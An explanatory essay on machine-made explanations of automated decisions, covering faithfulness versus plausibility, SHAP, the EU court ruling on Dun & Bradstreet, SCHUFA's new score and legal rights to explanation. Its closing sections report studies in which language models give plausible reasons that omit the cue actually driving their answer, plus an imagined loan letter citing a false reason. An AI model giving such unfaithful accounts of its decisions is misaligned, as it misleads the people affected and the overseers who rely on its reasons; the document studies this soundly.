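# Machine-made explanations of AI decisions in courts, medicine and public administration: their uses and the risks of relying on them

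## What a machine-made explanation is and why institutions want one

Banks, hospitals, courts and public offices use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a diagnosis, a benefit or parole. These programs find statistical patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones. Many are too complex for anyone to follow, so institutions attach explanations to the results. A machine-made explanation is text, numbers or a chart that software generates to show why a particular decision came out as it did. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) notes that MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a large explanation component. The research field is now called explainable AI, or XAI. Demand for explanations has grown, partly because European legislation contains a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. *Data Governance for Generative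 and Agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the wording of that right. More explanations are also available now because language models, the programs behind chatbots, can write fluent reasons for almost any result.

### One refusal and three explanations

A woman applies to a bank for a loan of $20,000. The bank's model gives her application 570 points, the bank lends from 600 upwards, and it turns her down. (The case is imaginary, though some of its details adapt examples by Martens and colleagues.) When she asks why, the bank could send her a list of weighted factors:

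> Average applicant: 640. Monthly income of $2,800: −45. Short credit history: −30. Another open loan: −10. No missed payments: +15. Your score: 570.

It could send one sentence about what would have changed the result:

> If your monthly income had been $3,000, we would have approved the loan.

Or it could have a language model write to her:

> Thank you for your application. We value your careful payment record. However, you changed employer eight months ago, and we look for a longer period of stable employment for a loan of this size.

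The letter reads best, and it is wrong. Employment history is not among the model's inputs.

A feature attribution lists how much each input supposedly contributed to a result. SHAP is a widely used method for producing such lists. The numbers look tidy but can be somewhat unstable. Martens and colleagues point out that the approximate version of SHAP may return two different sets of important factors when it is run twice on the same case with different random seeds.

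The sentence about income is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. It is short and offers the applicant recourse, meaning a change she can make that would alter the decision. Some counterfactuals offer no recourse. "If you were a man, we would have approved the loan" might be true of the same model, but it would give her nothing to act on, except perhaps grounds for a lawsuit. A refusal usually has many counterfactuals, and the bank chooses which one to show her.

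The bank could have produced the letter in two ways. If the scoring model made the decision and the bank then asked a language model to write it up, the letter is a post-hoc explanation, which is one produced after the decision by a separate method from the one that made it. The list and the sentence are normally post-hoc explanations too. If the bank instead gave the language model the whole file and asked for a verdict with reasons, the letter is a self-explanation, a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes self-explanations that take the form of step-by-step reasoning, a list of the words that mattered most, or a counterfactual. A language model can therefore write something that looks exactly like the bank's list or sentence without any of the calculation used to produce them.

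The bank could also have avoided the problem by using an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to result. A one-page table of points would do, since the applicant could add up her own score. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, adopts the strict test that a person should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A very long rule list fails this test, although a specialist can still inspect it piece by piece. A large neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, fails the test and can't be inspected piece by piece either.

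### Faithful and plausible

Two words carry most of the weight in what follows, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are the usual reference for both. A faithful explanation names what actually produced the decision. A plausible explanation is one that a reader finds convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Neither property brings the other with it, and variants of the loan case fill all four boxes. (For the top right one, suppose that the model had learned to mark down round sums.)

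| | Convincing to the applicant | Unconvincing to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Names what moved the score | "Your income was $200 a month too low." | "You asked for a round sum." |
| Names something else | "You changed employer eight months ago." | "You applied on a Tuesday." |

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats plausibility as relative to the user's knowledge and biases, so a statistician and a first-time borrower may disagree about whether the same explanation is plausible. An accurate explanation can also fail to convince because nobody can read it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), about a technique that puts a language model's internal states into words, raises the possibility that a second program could perfectly reconstruct a state from text that is gibberish to humans.

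The dangerous explanations are those in the bottom left box. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that she takes to reflect how the model works. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. A confusing explanation would at least make her ask questions.

Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are also the hardest kind to detect from the outside. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, but they cannot measure faithfulness that way, because a person who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations improve people's performance does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer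 is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words, and their performance would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

Researchers instead remove or alter the factor that an explanation cites and see whether the decision changes. An analyst at the bank could set the applicant's time with her employer to ten years and run the model again. If the result was still 570, the letter's explanation would fail the test. Self-explanations are harder to test because the same model makes the decision and explains it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and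 the model. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the demand for user-friendly products pushes developers towards plausibility, possibly at the expense of faithfulness.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of cases. They apply the same scepticism to interpretable models. Researchers once treated attention weights (numbers inside a language model that govern how much it draws on each word) as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that.

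Zerilli thinks an applicant needs less from an explanation than the critics of XAI demand. We can usually judge a council's ban on tall buildings from a sentence about what the councillors believed and wished to protect, without knowing what happened in their brains. By the same standard, an explanation of a model may simplify heavily and ignore the inner workings of the network, provided that it has the form of a reason and lets people predict how the system will behave on other inputs. The bank's letter fails even this lenient standard, because anyone who believed it would wrongly predict approval for the same woman with ten years in her job. Zerilli also assumes that a scoring model has no motive to deceive. That seems a fair assumption about the model, but the bank that chooses among its explanations may well have such a motive.

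### Explanation and justification

Suppose the bank withdraws the letter and writes instead that its lending rules cap repayments at a third of income, that hers would exceed the cap, and that the refusal was therefore correct. This could all be true even if the model had marked her down for her postcode. The bank has now given a justification, which is an argument that a decision is right or lawful and may differ from what caused the decision. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the same distinction for models that answer questions about images, where a sound argument for the right answer need not describe how the model reached it. An explanation can also be faithful without justifying anything, such as "The model deducted points because you are a woman."

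Papers disagree about whether an institution should justify a decision or explain how it was made. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, supports justification. It argues that listing the model's weights may mislead applicants, and that they gain more from learning which categories of data the lender used, why those categories are pertinent and how the resulting profile enters the decision. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision process and don't want to be persuaded to accept the result, even when it is correct. This second position looks stronger for an applicant who wants to contest a refusal, because a lender can defend its decision in general terms without disclosing a mistake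 in the applicant's file.

Still, the true cause of a decision may not tell a person what she wants to know. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, considers a mortgage applicant who learns that her lack of a long loan history made the difference. The lender may have good grounds to treat a long history as a sign of responsible borrowing, or a long history may simply be more common among wealthier people, which would make the criterion harder to defend. Taylor argues that people often want the reason behind a factor, and that it is not clear a model has reasons at all.

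These difficulties arose in law long before they arose in computing. Reason-giving is the legal and administrative practice of stating reasons for a decision, and it usually mixes explanation with justification. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) draws two principles from administrative law that are relevant to machines. First, only the reasons the decider relied on at the time count, not better ones thought of later. Second, whether the decider gave adequate reasons is a separate question from whether the decision was right.

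### Four functions of reason-giving

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four purposes of giving reasons for a decision: to improve the decision, to secure due process (a fair chance to answer the case against oneself), to respect people as agents, and to strengthen the decider's authority. It argues that machine-made explanations serve only the last of these well. *Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023), a longer companion article, supplies much of the detail.

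Having to write down reasons improves decisions. Writing slows the decision-maker down, exposes gaps in the reasoning, and rules out motives that nobody would want to put on paper. A judge sometimes finds that she cannot write a justification for the ruling she favoured. Even expecting to give reasons has some of this effect. A machine-made explanation doesn't improve a scoring model's decision in this way, because the model calculates its result without using the explanation, which another program generates afterwards.

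Reasons matter for due process because they give the person affected something to rebut, help her estimate whether an appeal is worth the money, and leave a record from which a reviewing court can retrace the decision. The objection to relying on machine-made explanations for this is partly technical. The output of an explainable AI (XAI) method is an approximation, closer to a clue than to an explanation in the legal sense, and a specialist has to follow it up to find the actual cause. Most lay people could not read the usual charts. The objection also concerns incentives. A bank that has turned down an applicant has interests opposed to hers, but it supplies the explanation and can often choose among several technically defensible ones.

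Respect for human agency is the hardest function to define. Giving someone reasons treats her as a person who can weigh them and object, which helps explain why supreme courts publish reasons even though no further appeal exists. It also affirms the decider's own standing as a responsible agent, and this part of the function is lost when the decider is a machine. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues seem to doubt that a program's output can show respect to the applicant, but they leave the question to philosophers.

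Finally, explanations give decisions authority, because people accept rulings more readily when reasons come with them. Machine-made explanations may do this better than human ones. The authors find this alarming because an explanation can raise trust without justifying it. They cite early tests of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, which produced coherent explanations even for nonsensical answers. They also cite a review of several decades of research on explanations, up to 2017, in which work on persuading users and raising their trust had grown sharply while work on transparency had stalled. The danger is overreliance, or accepting a machine's output when it is wrong.

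### Where a person decides or an appeal exists

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not measure what happens to applicants who receive explanations. Their claim about better decisions also assumes that a machine has replaced the human decider, but often a person still decides. A caseworker who must sign a refusal is still under pressure to have good reasons, and an explanation might show her that the model relied on last year's income. They partly concede this, saying that explanations may influence developers, auditors and others around a model, though they want evidence of it. They also accept that XAI could serve people's rights under adequate guardrails.

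Difficulty justifying a ruling in writing can warn a judge that the ruling is wrong. A language model can remove that warning by writing the justification for her. If a caseworker signs reasons she did not compose, a person still approves the decision, but she has not tested it by working out the reasons herself. This may be why, as *Record Sufficiency* reports, the legal scholar Cobbe suggests that English law may need a way for a nominated decision-maker to show that she did not simply adopt a system's output.

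The case for explanations is stronger where a decision can be appealed. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that the interface that explains a decision should also help the claimant challenge it, by giving information on missing evidence, deadlines and procedural steps. People who cannot afford a lawyer would gain most. The interface would not advise claimants on whether to appeal, though the paper concedes that the line between information and advice is blurry. The proposal also requires explanations to reflect the agency's actual reasons. The paper notes that reasons written by officials may also fail to do this, since no court can see into an official's mind.

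Some of this help, such as telling people about a deadline, is useful even if the explanation misstates what moved the score. Advice on how to strengthen a claim does depend on faithfulness. If the bank's letter gave the wrong reason, the woman who received it would stay in her job for another year, apply again on the same income and quite possibly get the same answer. Machines have one advantage over officials, which is that an agency can rerun a model with a single fact changed but can't do the same with a person.

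Taylor has doubts much like those of Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, and concludes from them that institutions should stop looking for reasons in opaque systems and judge the systems by their outcomes. An outcome test might well reveal that a lender's model shuts out a whole neighbourhood, but it would not show an individual applicant what to change. Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve the goals that made people want explanations.

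### The benefits on offer

Institutions have an interest of their own in all this. Among the purposes of explanation that Martens and colleagues list is greater acceptance of the AI system, which is close to the authority function under another name. The benefits that advocates propose for other people are more specific:

- Applicants could see which facts counted against them, correct any that are wrong, and find out whether they have recourse. Where they have none, Taylor argues, knowing this still helps, because they can try another insurer or lender.
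- Appeal bodies would have a statement of reasons to test against the file. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) goes further and has software check explanations against statutory requirements, so that a reviewer can see whether the reasons are legally adequate.
- Auditors and regulators could look across many decisions for factors that the institution should not be using, or is applying unequally. They need formal and complete documentation, which may conflict with the simplicity that applicants want.
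- Front-line staff could catch a model's faulty reasoning before a decision goes out, and would have something to tell the person across the desk.

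## A credit score explained to a customer in Vienna

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that sells assessments of people's ability to pay. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how the firm had reached its result. The firm gave her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Yet the score and the details that came with it showed that she had very good credit, which gave the operator no reason to refuse her.

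CK spent years trying to get a better answer, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to disclose more. The firm challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the City Council of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The council refused, saying the firm had already told her enough, although it had told her nothing new since losing. She challenged the refusal in court, and the Vienna court hearing her case asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, what a proper explanation has to contain. The Court of Justice gave its answer on 27 February 2025.

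An explanation could help someone like CK catch a mistake, since a credit bureau's records may be out of date or belong to somebody else. The Court had this in mind when it described access to one's data as a way to correct errors and contest a decision. CK needs no statistics for this, but she does need the explanation to be about the calculation that lost her the contract.

"Equal weighting" sounds fair, and many customers would probably have found it plausible. CK could tell that something was wrong only because the good score contradicted the refusal. If the firm had sent her a poor score with the same sentence, she could not have known whether the sentence was true.

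### What the Court required

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble, which, unlike the articles, is not binding. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found no general right of this kind and expected that the Court would eventually have to decide. The Court has now ruled that when a fully automated decision significantly affects someone, she has a right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result it gave in her case.

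The firm has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and she must be able to understand which of her data it used. The word "actually" means that the Court requires a faithful explanation. A description of some other reasonable way of scoring people would not meet that standard, however clear it was.

The Court saw two possible reasons for the contradictory answer CK received. The firm might never have sent her the profile it prepared for the phone operator, in which case she can claim it under her ordinary right to see her data. Or the firm might have produced two different results, one by equal weighting and another that the operator used. Then it has to explain why they differ and how it arrived at the one the operator used. The judges did not decide which had happened. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case,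 *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court interprets the law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had thought that CK should get much more, including the personal data that went into the score, the formula, the value the firm had assigned to her on each factor, and the bands within which different people receive the same value. The firm would also have had to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the formula against other cases.

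The Court, however, held that merely sending a customer a complex formula does not satisfy the regulation, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm can't use complexity as an excuse. This protects customers from a firm that would like to overwhelm them with mathematics, but it also means that the explanation they are entitled to may not contain enough detail to verify it. The Vienna court had worried about this, since it thought a right to information would be worthless if a firm could supply false information undetected.

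The judges said the national court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell CK instead how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not call it that. The Court offered it as one acceptable form and did not require it.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrets from the start. Austrian law generally excluded access if it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance this way. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a secret, or other people's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the customer may see. An official or a judge may therefore do the checking that the Vienna expert wanted CK to do herself.

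### Thirty points with two causes

Suppose that a phone operator accepts customers who have 600 points and that an applicant has 570. The scoring model has deducted 30 points, which it does only if an applicant's income is low *and* she has moved to her address recently. A low income alone costs nothing, and neither does a recent move. A scorer with a rule this simple could comply with the judgment in a few sentences:

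> We used your income, your payment record and the date you moved to your current address. You scored 570 points and the operator requires 600. We deducted 30 points because your income is low and you moved recently. We would not have deducted points for either fact alone, so you would have had a contract if one of them had been different.

This explanation names the data, states the principle and includes a what-if, though it might not satisfy a particular court. But a large model may contain thousands of such combinations, and nobody could write a sentence for each, so scorers who use these models tend to use a feature attribution method such as SHAP.

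SHAP takes its arithmetic from the Shapley value, a formula in game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. Here the inputs are the workers and the lost points are the proceeds. The calculation starts from a baseline applicant, swaps in the real applicant's facts one at a time, and records how the deduction changes. Because the order of swapping can affect the answer, it averages over all the orders. With two inputs there are only two orders:

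> Income's share = ½ × [v(income) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(address)]
>
> Address's share = ½ × [v(address) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(income)]

Here v is the number of points deducted when the inputs in brackets have the real applicant's values and the rest keep the baseline's. The first half of income's share comes from swapping in her income before her address, and the second half from swapping it in afterwards.

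The baseline applicant has a decent income and a long-standing address. Swapping in either the low income or the recent address alone leaves the score unchanged, but swapping in both lowers it by 30 points. Income's share of that drop is therefore ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (30 − 0) = 15 points, and the same calculation gives the address the other 15.

If the baseline applicant instead has a decent income but also moved recently, swapping in the low income alone lowers the score by 30 points, because the recent address is already there. Income's share becomes ½ × (30 − 0) + ½ × (30 − 0) = 30. The address gets ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (30 − 30) = 0, since swapping one recent address for another changes nothing.

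| What the scorer reports | Low income | Recent move |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, against someone with neither | 15 points | 15 points |
| Shapley values, against someone who moved recently | 30 points | 0 points |
| Points regained by changing this fact alone | 30 points | 30 points |

In practice, SHAP averages over a reference group. If everyone in the group had a decent income and half of them had moved recently, income would get 22.5 points and the address 7.5. A group with a different mixture would give a different split, even for the same model and applicant.

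Every row of the table is accurate, but an applicant could draw different conclusions from each. Fixing one problem wins back all 30 points, but someone who reads the first row as advice would think it wins back only 15 and leaves her at 585, still short. Someone who reads the second row would conclude that her address played no part in the decision, even though having lived there longer would have got her the contract. The what-if that the Court suggested works best here, provided that the scorer mentions both facts. If the scorer wrote only that a higher income would have been enough, the explanation would be true but would omit the easier remedy of staying longer at the same address.

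### When the explainer would rather not be challenged

Bordt and colleagues base their case against post-hoc explanations on this freedom to choose. They think it does little harm where everyone wants the same thing. A company developing a tool to detect skin cancer wants doctors to find its explanations helpful, and when several methods give different answers, the doctors may learn something from each. But a bank that has refused a loan is in what they call an adversarial context. Because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, the bank has an incentive to pick one that gives her few grounds for doing so. Over a long relationship, bad explanations might make her trust the bank less, but a refused applicant may ask only once.

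Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason to report, although the law assumes that explanations are true. The model is a mathematical function with many inputs, and there are many defensible ways to measure how much each one mattered. A bank can therefore shape the explanation without lying, by choosing the method, its settings, the reference group and even the model, and an outsider will struggle to show that any of these choices was wrong.

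They demonstrated the problem on small public datasets. On an income dataset with 12 inputs, they applied four explanation methods to the same model's prediction for the same person. SHAP gave a good deal of weight to the first input, while a method called DiCE ranked the ninth as most important. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

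Changing the model can change the explanation even when the decision stays the same. Two models of a diabetes dataset agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP gave different explanations for a patient on whom they agreed. In the credit data, for a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked under one model also worked under another that had reached the same decision. On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP's explanations of a model that was 96% accurate were hard to tell apart from its explanations of the same type of model trained on random labels.

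Bordt and colleagues answer the objection that these methods disagree because each measures something slightly different. They say this supports their argument, since the applicant sees only the answer that the bank selected. A fairer objection is that many of the demonstrations concern single cases and none involves a real lender. They show that a lender could choose among explanations, but not how often anyone does so or how much applicants lose. The stakes can still be high, because a lender can also manipulate explanations to hide discrimination.

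Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner would need to run the model on cases of her choosing even to confirm that the explanations had anything to do with it. With that access, she might as well test the model for unfairness directly and ignore the bank's explanations. If she also had the source code and training data, she could rule out tampering. She still couldn't prove that the bank should have used a different explanation method, because no method is the correct one.

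### What an explanation can still do for an opponent

CK's experience suggests that a duty to explain is useful even to people who don't trust the explanation, because it forces their opponent to commit to a version of events. The explanation she received told her nothing useful about the calculation, but it was a written statement by the firm, and it clashed with what the firm had told the phone operator. The Vienna court took the clash as a clear sign that the information was contrary to the facts. If the firm had been allowed to say nothing, CK would have had a refusal and no evidence that anything was wrong.

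The judgment strengthens this effect. A firm that pleads a trade secret must now show the material to an authority or a court, so it knows that someone may compare its explanation with the real calculation. Bordt and colleagues would say that the authority or court should test the model and ignore the explanation, and for a complaint about discrimination they are probably right. But if the bureau had confused CK with a neighbour of the same name, testing the model on thousands of applicants would not reveal it. Only CK could spot that mistake, and only if someone told her which facts had counted. Examiners also have limited time, as Bordt and colleagues concede, and complaints help them decide where to look.

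This reply works much better against false explanations than against selective ones. A judge who inspected the model in the thirty-point example would find that both the 15–15 split and the 30–0 split described the procedure "actually applied", and the Court's wording gives her no ground for preferring either. The judgment does not narrow the choice, but lawmakers could, by fixing the reference group or by requiring a scorer to disclose every change that would have been enough on its own. Bordt and colleagues call post-hoc explanations "pointless or even harmful" where interests conflict. That seems too strong for disputes about the facts in someone's file, but about right for disputes over whether the model is fair.

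The one alternative they offer is to use an interpretable model. They expect much of their criticism would not apply to such models, though they knew of no research that tested them between parties with opposed interests. Germany has since begun something like a trial of the idea.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA is a private credit bureau that holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany, according to PwC Legal. Banks, landlords, online shops and phone companies consult it. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a new score that uses 12 criteria, compared with about 250 attributes in the previous one. Leitz's *So funktioniert der neue Schufa-Score* reports that Julia Gerhards, a lawyer at a German consumer advice centre, attributes the change to the Court's judgment in CK's case. SCHUFA gives other reasons, including new borrowing habits and people's wish to control their own data.

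Each criterion earns a fixed number of points, and the points add up to a score between 100 and 999. mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists all twelve, and their maximums do come to exactly 999. Five of them give the flavour:

| Criterion | Most points available | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Payment problems | 264 | People with none on record |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 | People with no enquiries |
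| Time at current address | 94 | People who have lived there for 20 years or more |
| Property loan | 55 | People who have one |
| Identity check | 38 | People who have completed one |

A system like this avoids most of the trouble in the thirty-point example. The deduction for a short stay at an address is the same whatever else is in the file, so the order of swapping makes no difference and the two halves of the Shapley formula are equal. A criterion's share is the gap between the applicant's points and the baseline's. The answer still depends on whom she compares herself with, but she can see the points table and choose the comparison. She can also work out how changes in her circumstances would affect her score. Completing an identity check would add 38 points. Staying at the same address for 20 years would add more, but it would take too long to be much help, and few people would take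 out a mortgage just to gain 55 points.

Knowing how the score works doesn't make its criteria reasonable. Gerhards objects that the bureau draws negative conclusions from choices that have nothing to do with whether people pay their bills. Her example is buying on invoice, which consumer advisers recommend as the safest way to pay online but which lowered the old score. She could not tell from the description of the new criteria whether that had changed. A person who moves house for a better job may lose points under the new system and can now see exactly how many, but that doesn't justify the loss.

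The points table also does not explain what some people most wanted to know, which is why their rating fell when the new score arrived. It accounts for their current rating, but the earlier one depends on SCHUFA's old model, which remains opaque. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), describes people whose ratings fell although their finances had not changed. One complained in March of dropping to "good" for no reason he or she could trace, and called the result neither transparent nor justified. Complaints collected by a consumer body are weak evidence of how common the problem is. By SCHUFA's own figures, reported by mobiFlip, about 62% of the people it rates are in the top class.

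At the end of September, Hampel and Heck of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, in *Was die Schufa lieber nicht erzählt*, and the broadcaster NDR reported a more serious difficulty: the new score was not the only one in use. Since the summer of 2025 SCHUFA has also offered lenders a mortgage score, which it calculates differently and does not show in its consumer app, according to the news report *Bericht*. Some large customers can also buy summary data, such as the number and total value of a person's loans, and feed it into their own risk models, and SCHUFA can't say how they use it.

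SCHUFA replies that it never promised a single score. In dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, it says that it is reducing about 50 scores to a few, and that the new one should account for about 80% of them by the end of 2028. It also says it will publish the mortgage score's criteria once that score becomes relevant to consumers. Its position has some support, since it sends out the mortgage score only about 300 times a week, compared with about 300,000 times for the new score. But a mortgage is the largest loan most people ever take, so those 300 applicants might reasonably consider the mortgage score relevant already.

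The episode suggests how a credit bureau and the people it scores could still have opposed interests after a switch to interpretable models. A bureau with a fully transparent score has little room to choose among explanations of it. But it can sell lenders a second product, and the person affected may then receive a completely accurate explanation of a score that did not determine the outcome of her case. CK made much the same complaint.

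### Who owes the explanation

SCHUFA points out that banks decide for themselves whether to lend. This leaves the question of who has to explain a refusal when one company calculates the score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions can apply to the company that calculates the score if the score plays a decisive role. German courts then had to work out when a score is decisive. In January 2026 a court in Bamberg took a narrow view. Merely producing a score or passing it on is not enough, according to OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026).

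Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed the question on 21 October 2026, in cases four people had brought over SCHUFA's old scores. It agreed that calculating a score does not by itself create a duty to explain it. The person affected has to show that the score was decisive for a decision that seriously disadvantaged her. But *SCHUFA-Urteil*, an account of the ruling on a German technology site, reports that courts will presume the score was the cause if SCHUFA sent it to a company and a refusal followed soon afterwards. The judges added that SCHUFA's 2023 letters to the four, which listed scores, rating levels and types of data, would not be enough where the duty applies.

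They left the most practical question, how detailed the explanation has to be, to the appeal court in Dresden. In Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa*, a lawyer at the privacy organisation noyb says the ruling undermines the right, since people must prove a disadvantage before they can learn anything. The criticism has some force, because people may want to correct an error before they apply for a loan. New German legislation will help them. ZDFheute's *Wie entsteht der Schufa-Score?* reports that from 20 November 2026 credit bureaus must disclose on request every score they have calculated for a person in the past 12 months, the data behind it and the criteria that influenced it most. The old scores will remain in use until the end of 2028, so the rules on explaining them still matter.

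Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that, unlike the GDPR right, also covers decisions in which a person had the final say. Bordt and colleagues were writing about a draft of the act that contained no clear duty to explain individual decisions. Under the final act, people can ask the institution that used a high-risk AI system, which for a loan means the bank, for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring is on the list of high-risk uses. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same list, so that is the realistic date for lenders to plan around.

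American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't simply say that she failed to reach the required score. But under the regulation's official commentary, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. Lenders may also select the reasons in more than one way, such as by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for everyone who applied. As in the thirty-point example, these two baselines may put different factors at the top of the list.

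California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making will apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses that use it for significant decisions, including lending. Consumers will be able to ask about the system's logic and how it led to the outcome in their case. The effect on ordinary bank loans may be modest, because the state's privacy statute exempts much of the data that federal financial law already covers.

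## Asking a language model why it decided

A credit bureau can look up the formula behind its score, even if it never shows it to the customer. A business that gives its files to a language model has no such formula, so it may be tempted to ask the model to explain its decisions. The Dutch data protection authority ran a workshop on such explanations at a privacy conference in May 2026. According to the workshop notice, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the authority sees automated decisions increasing rapidly while language models spread through workplace software.

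A car-hire firm might use a language model to accept or refuse online applications and give a reason for each decision. Suppose it refuses a man and writes that he has held his licence for only 14 months. He can understand this without help, and he can ask whether two years would be enough or whether a more experienced co-driver would make a difference. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, count such conversations among the advantages of self-explanations over other techniques. The explanation might also help the firm's staff notice that the model had misread the date on the licence. But the file might also contain a clerk's note saying "We turned him down last year." If that note tipped the decision, waiting another ten months to reach two years won't help him.

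### Before the answer or after it

A language model generates text in small pieces and calculates each piece from all the text so far, including its own. If the firm's model writes "Refuse" and then a reason, the written reason can't have influenced the refusal, because it didn't exist yet. The model calculates the reason partly from the word "Refuse", and a text in which an applicant has been refused is likely to continue with a respectable ground for refusing him. That ground may be the real cause of the refusal, but the procedure doesn't ensure that it is.

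Many newer models write out their reasoning, often several pages of it, before they answer. This text is usually called a chain of thought. The model calculates its answer partly from this text, so the text can affect the answer and looks more trustworthy than a reason added afterwards. It can still mislead in two ways. First, the reasoning may make no difference to the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested for this in 2023 by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises their finding that models could still reach the correct answer. Second, the reasoning may affect the answer but leave something out. For example, the clerk's note could make every sentence in the applicant's favour a little less likely without being mentioned.

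Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt self-explanations for a more basic reason. A model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and, they argue, has no access to information about how that process went. They add that asking for an explanation can affect the answer, so the firm may get a different decision if it also asks for reasons.

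### Planting a cue

Nobody can read the cause of an answer directly off a large model, so researchers plant a cause of their own and see whether the explanation mentions it. The standard test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
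3. Keep the question only if the model has switched to the option that the cue suggested.
4. Read the explanation and check whether it gives the cue as a reason.

Suppose a researcher tries this on 100 questions. The model keeps its answer on 74 of them, switches to the suggested option on 20, and switches to some other option on 6. Eight of the 20 explanations for the suggested option mention the professor, so the faithfulness rate is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. The other 12 use chemistry or history to justify an answer that the model gave only after somebody suggested it. The rate excludes the 80 questions on which the cue failed, because an explanation doesn't need to mention something that made no difference.

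The third step isn't fully reliable, because models can give different answers to the same prompt. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that even removing a comma can change an answer. If 3 of the 20 switches would have happened anyway, the explanations for those 3 correctly left out the professor, and the rate becomes 8 ÷ 17, or 47%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they gave models difficult reasoning tasks along with cues, such as an expert's suggested answer or a pattern in where the right answers appeared in the worked examples. The cues systematically influenced the answers, but the reasoning text did not mention them. This was early evidence that writing the reasons before the answer does not make them faithful.

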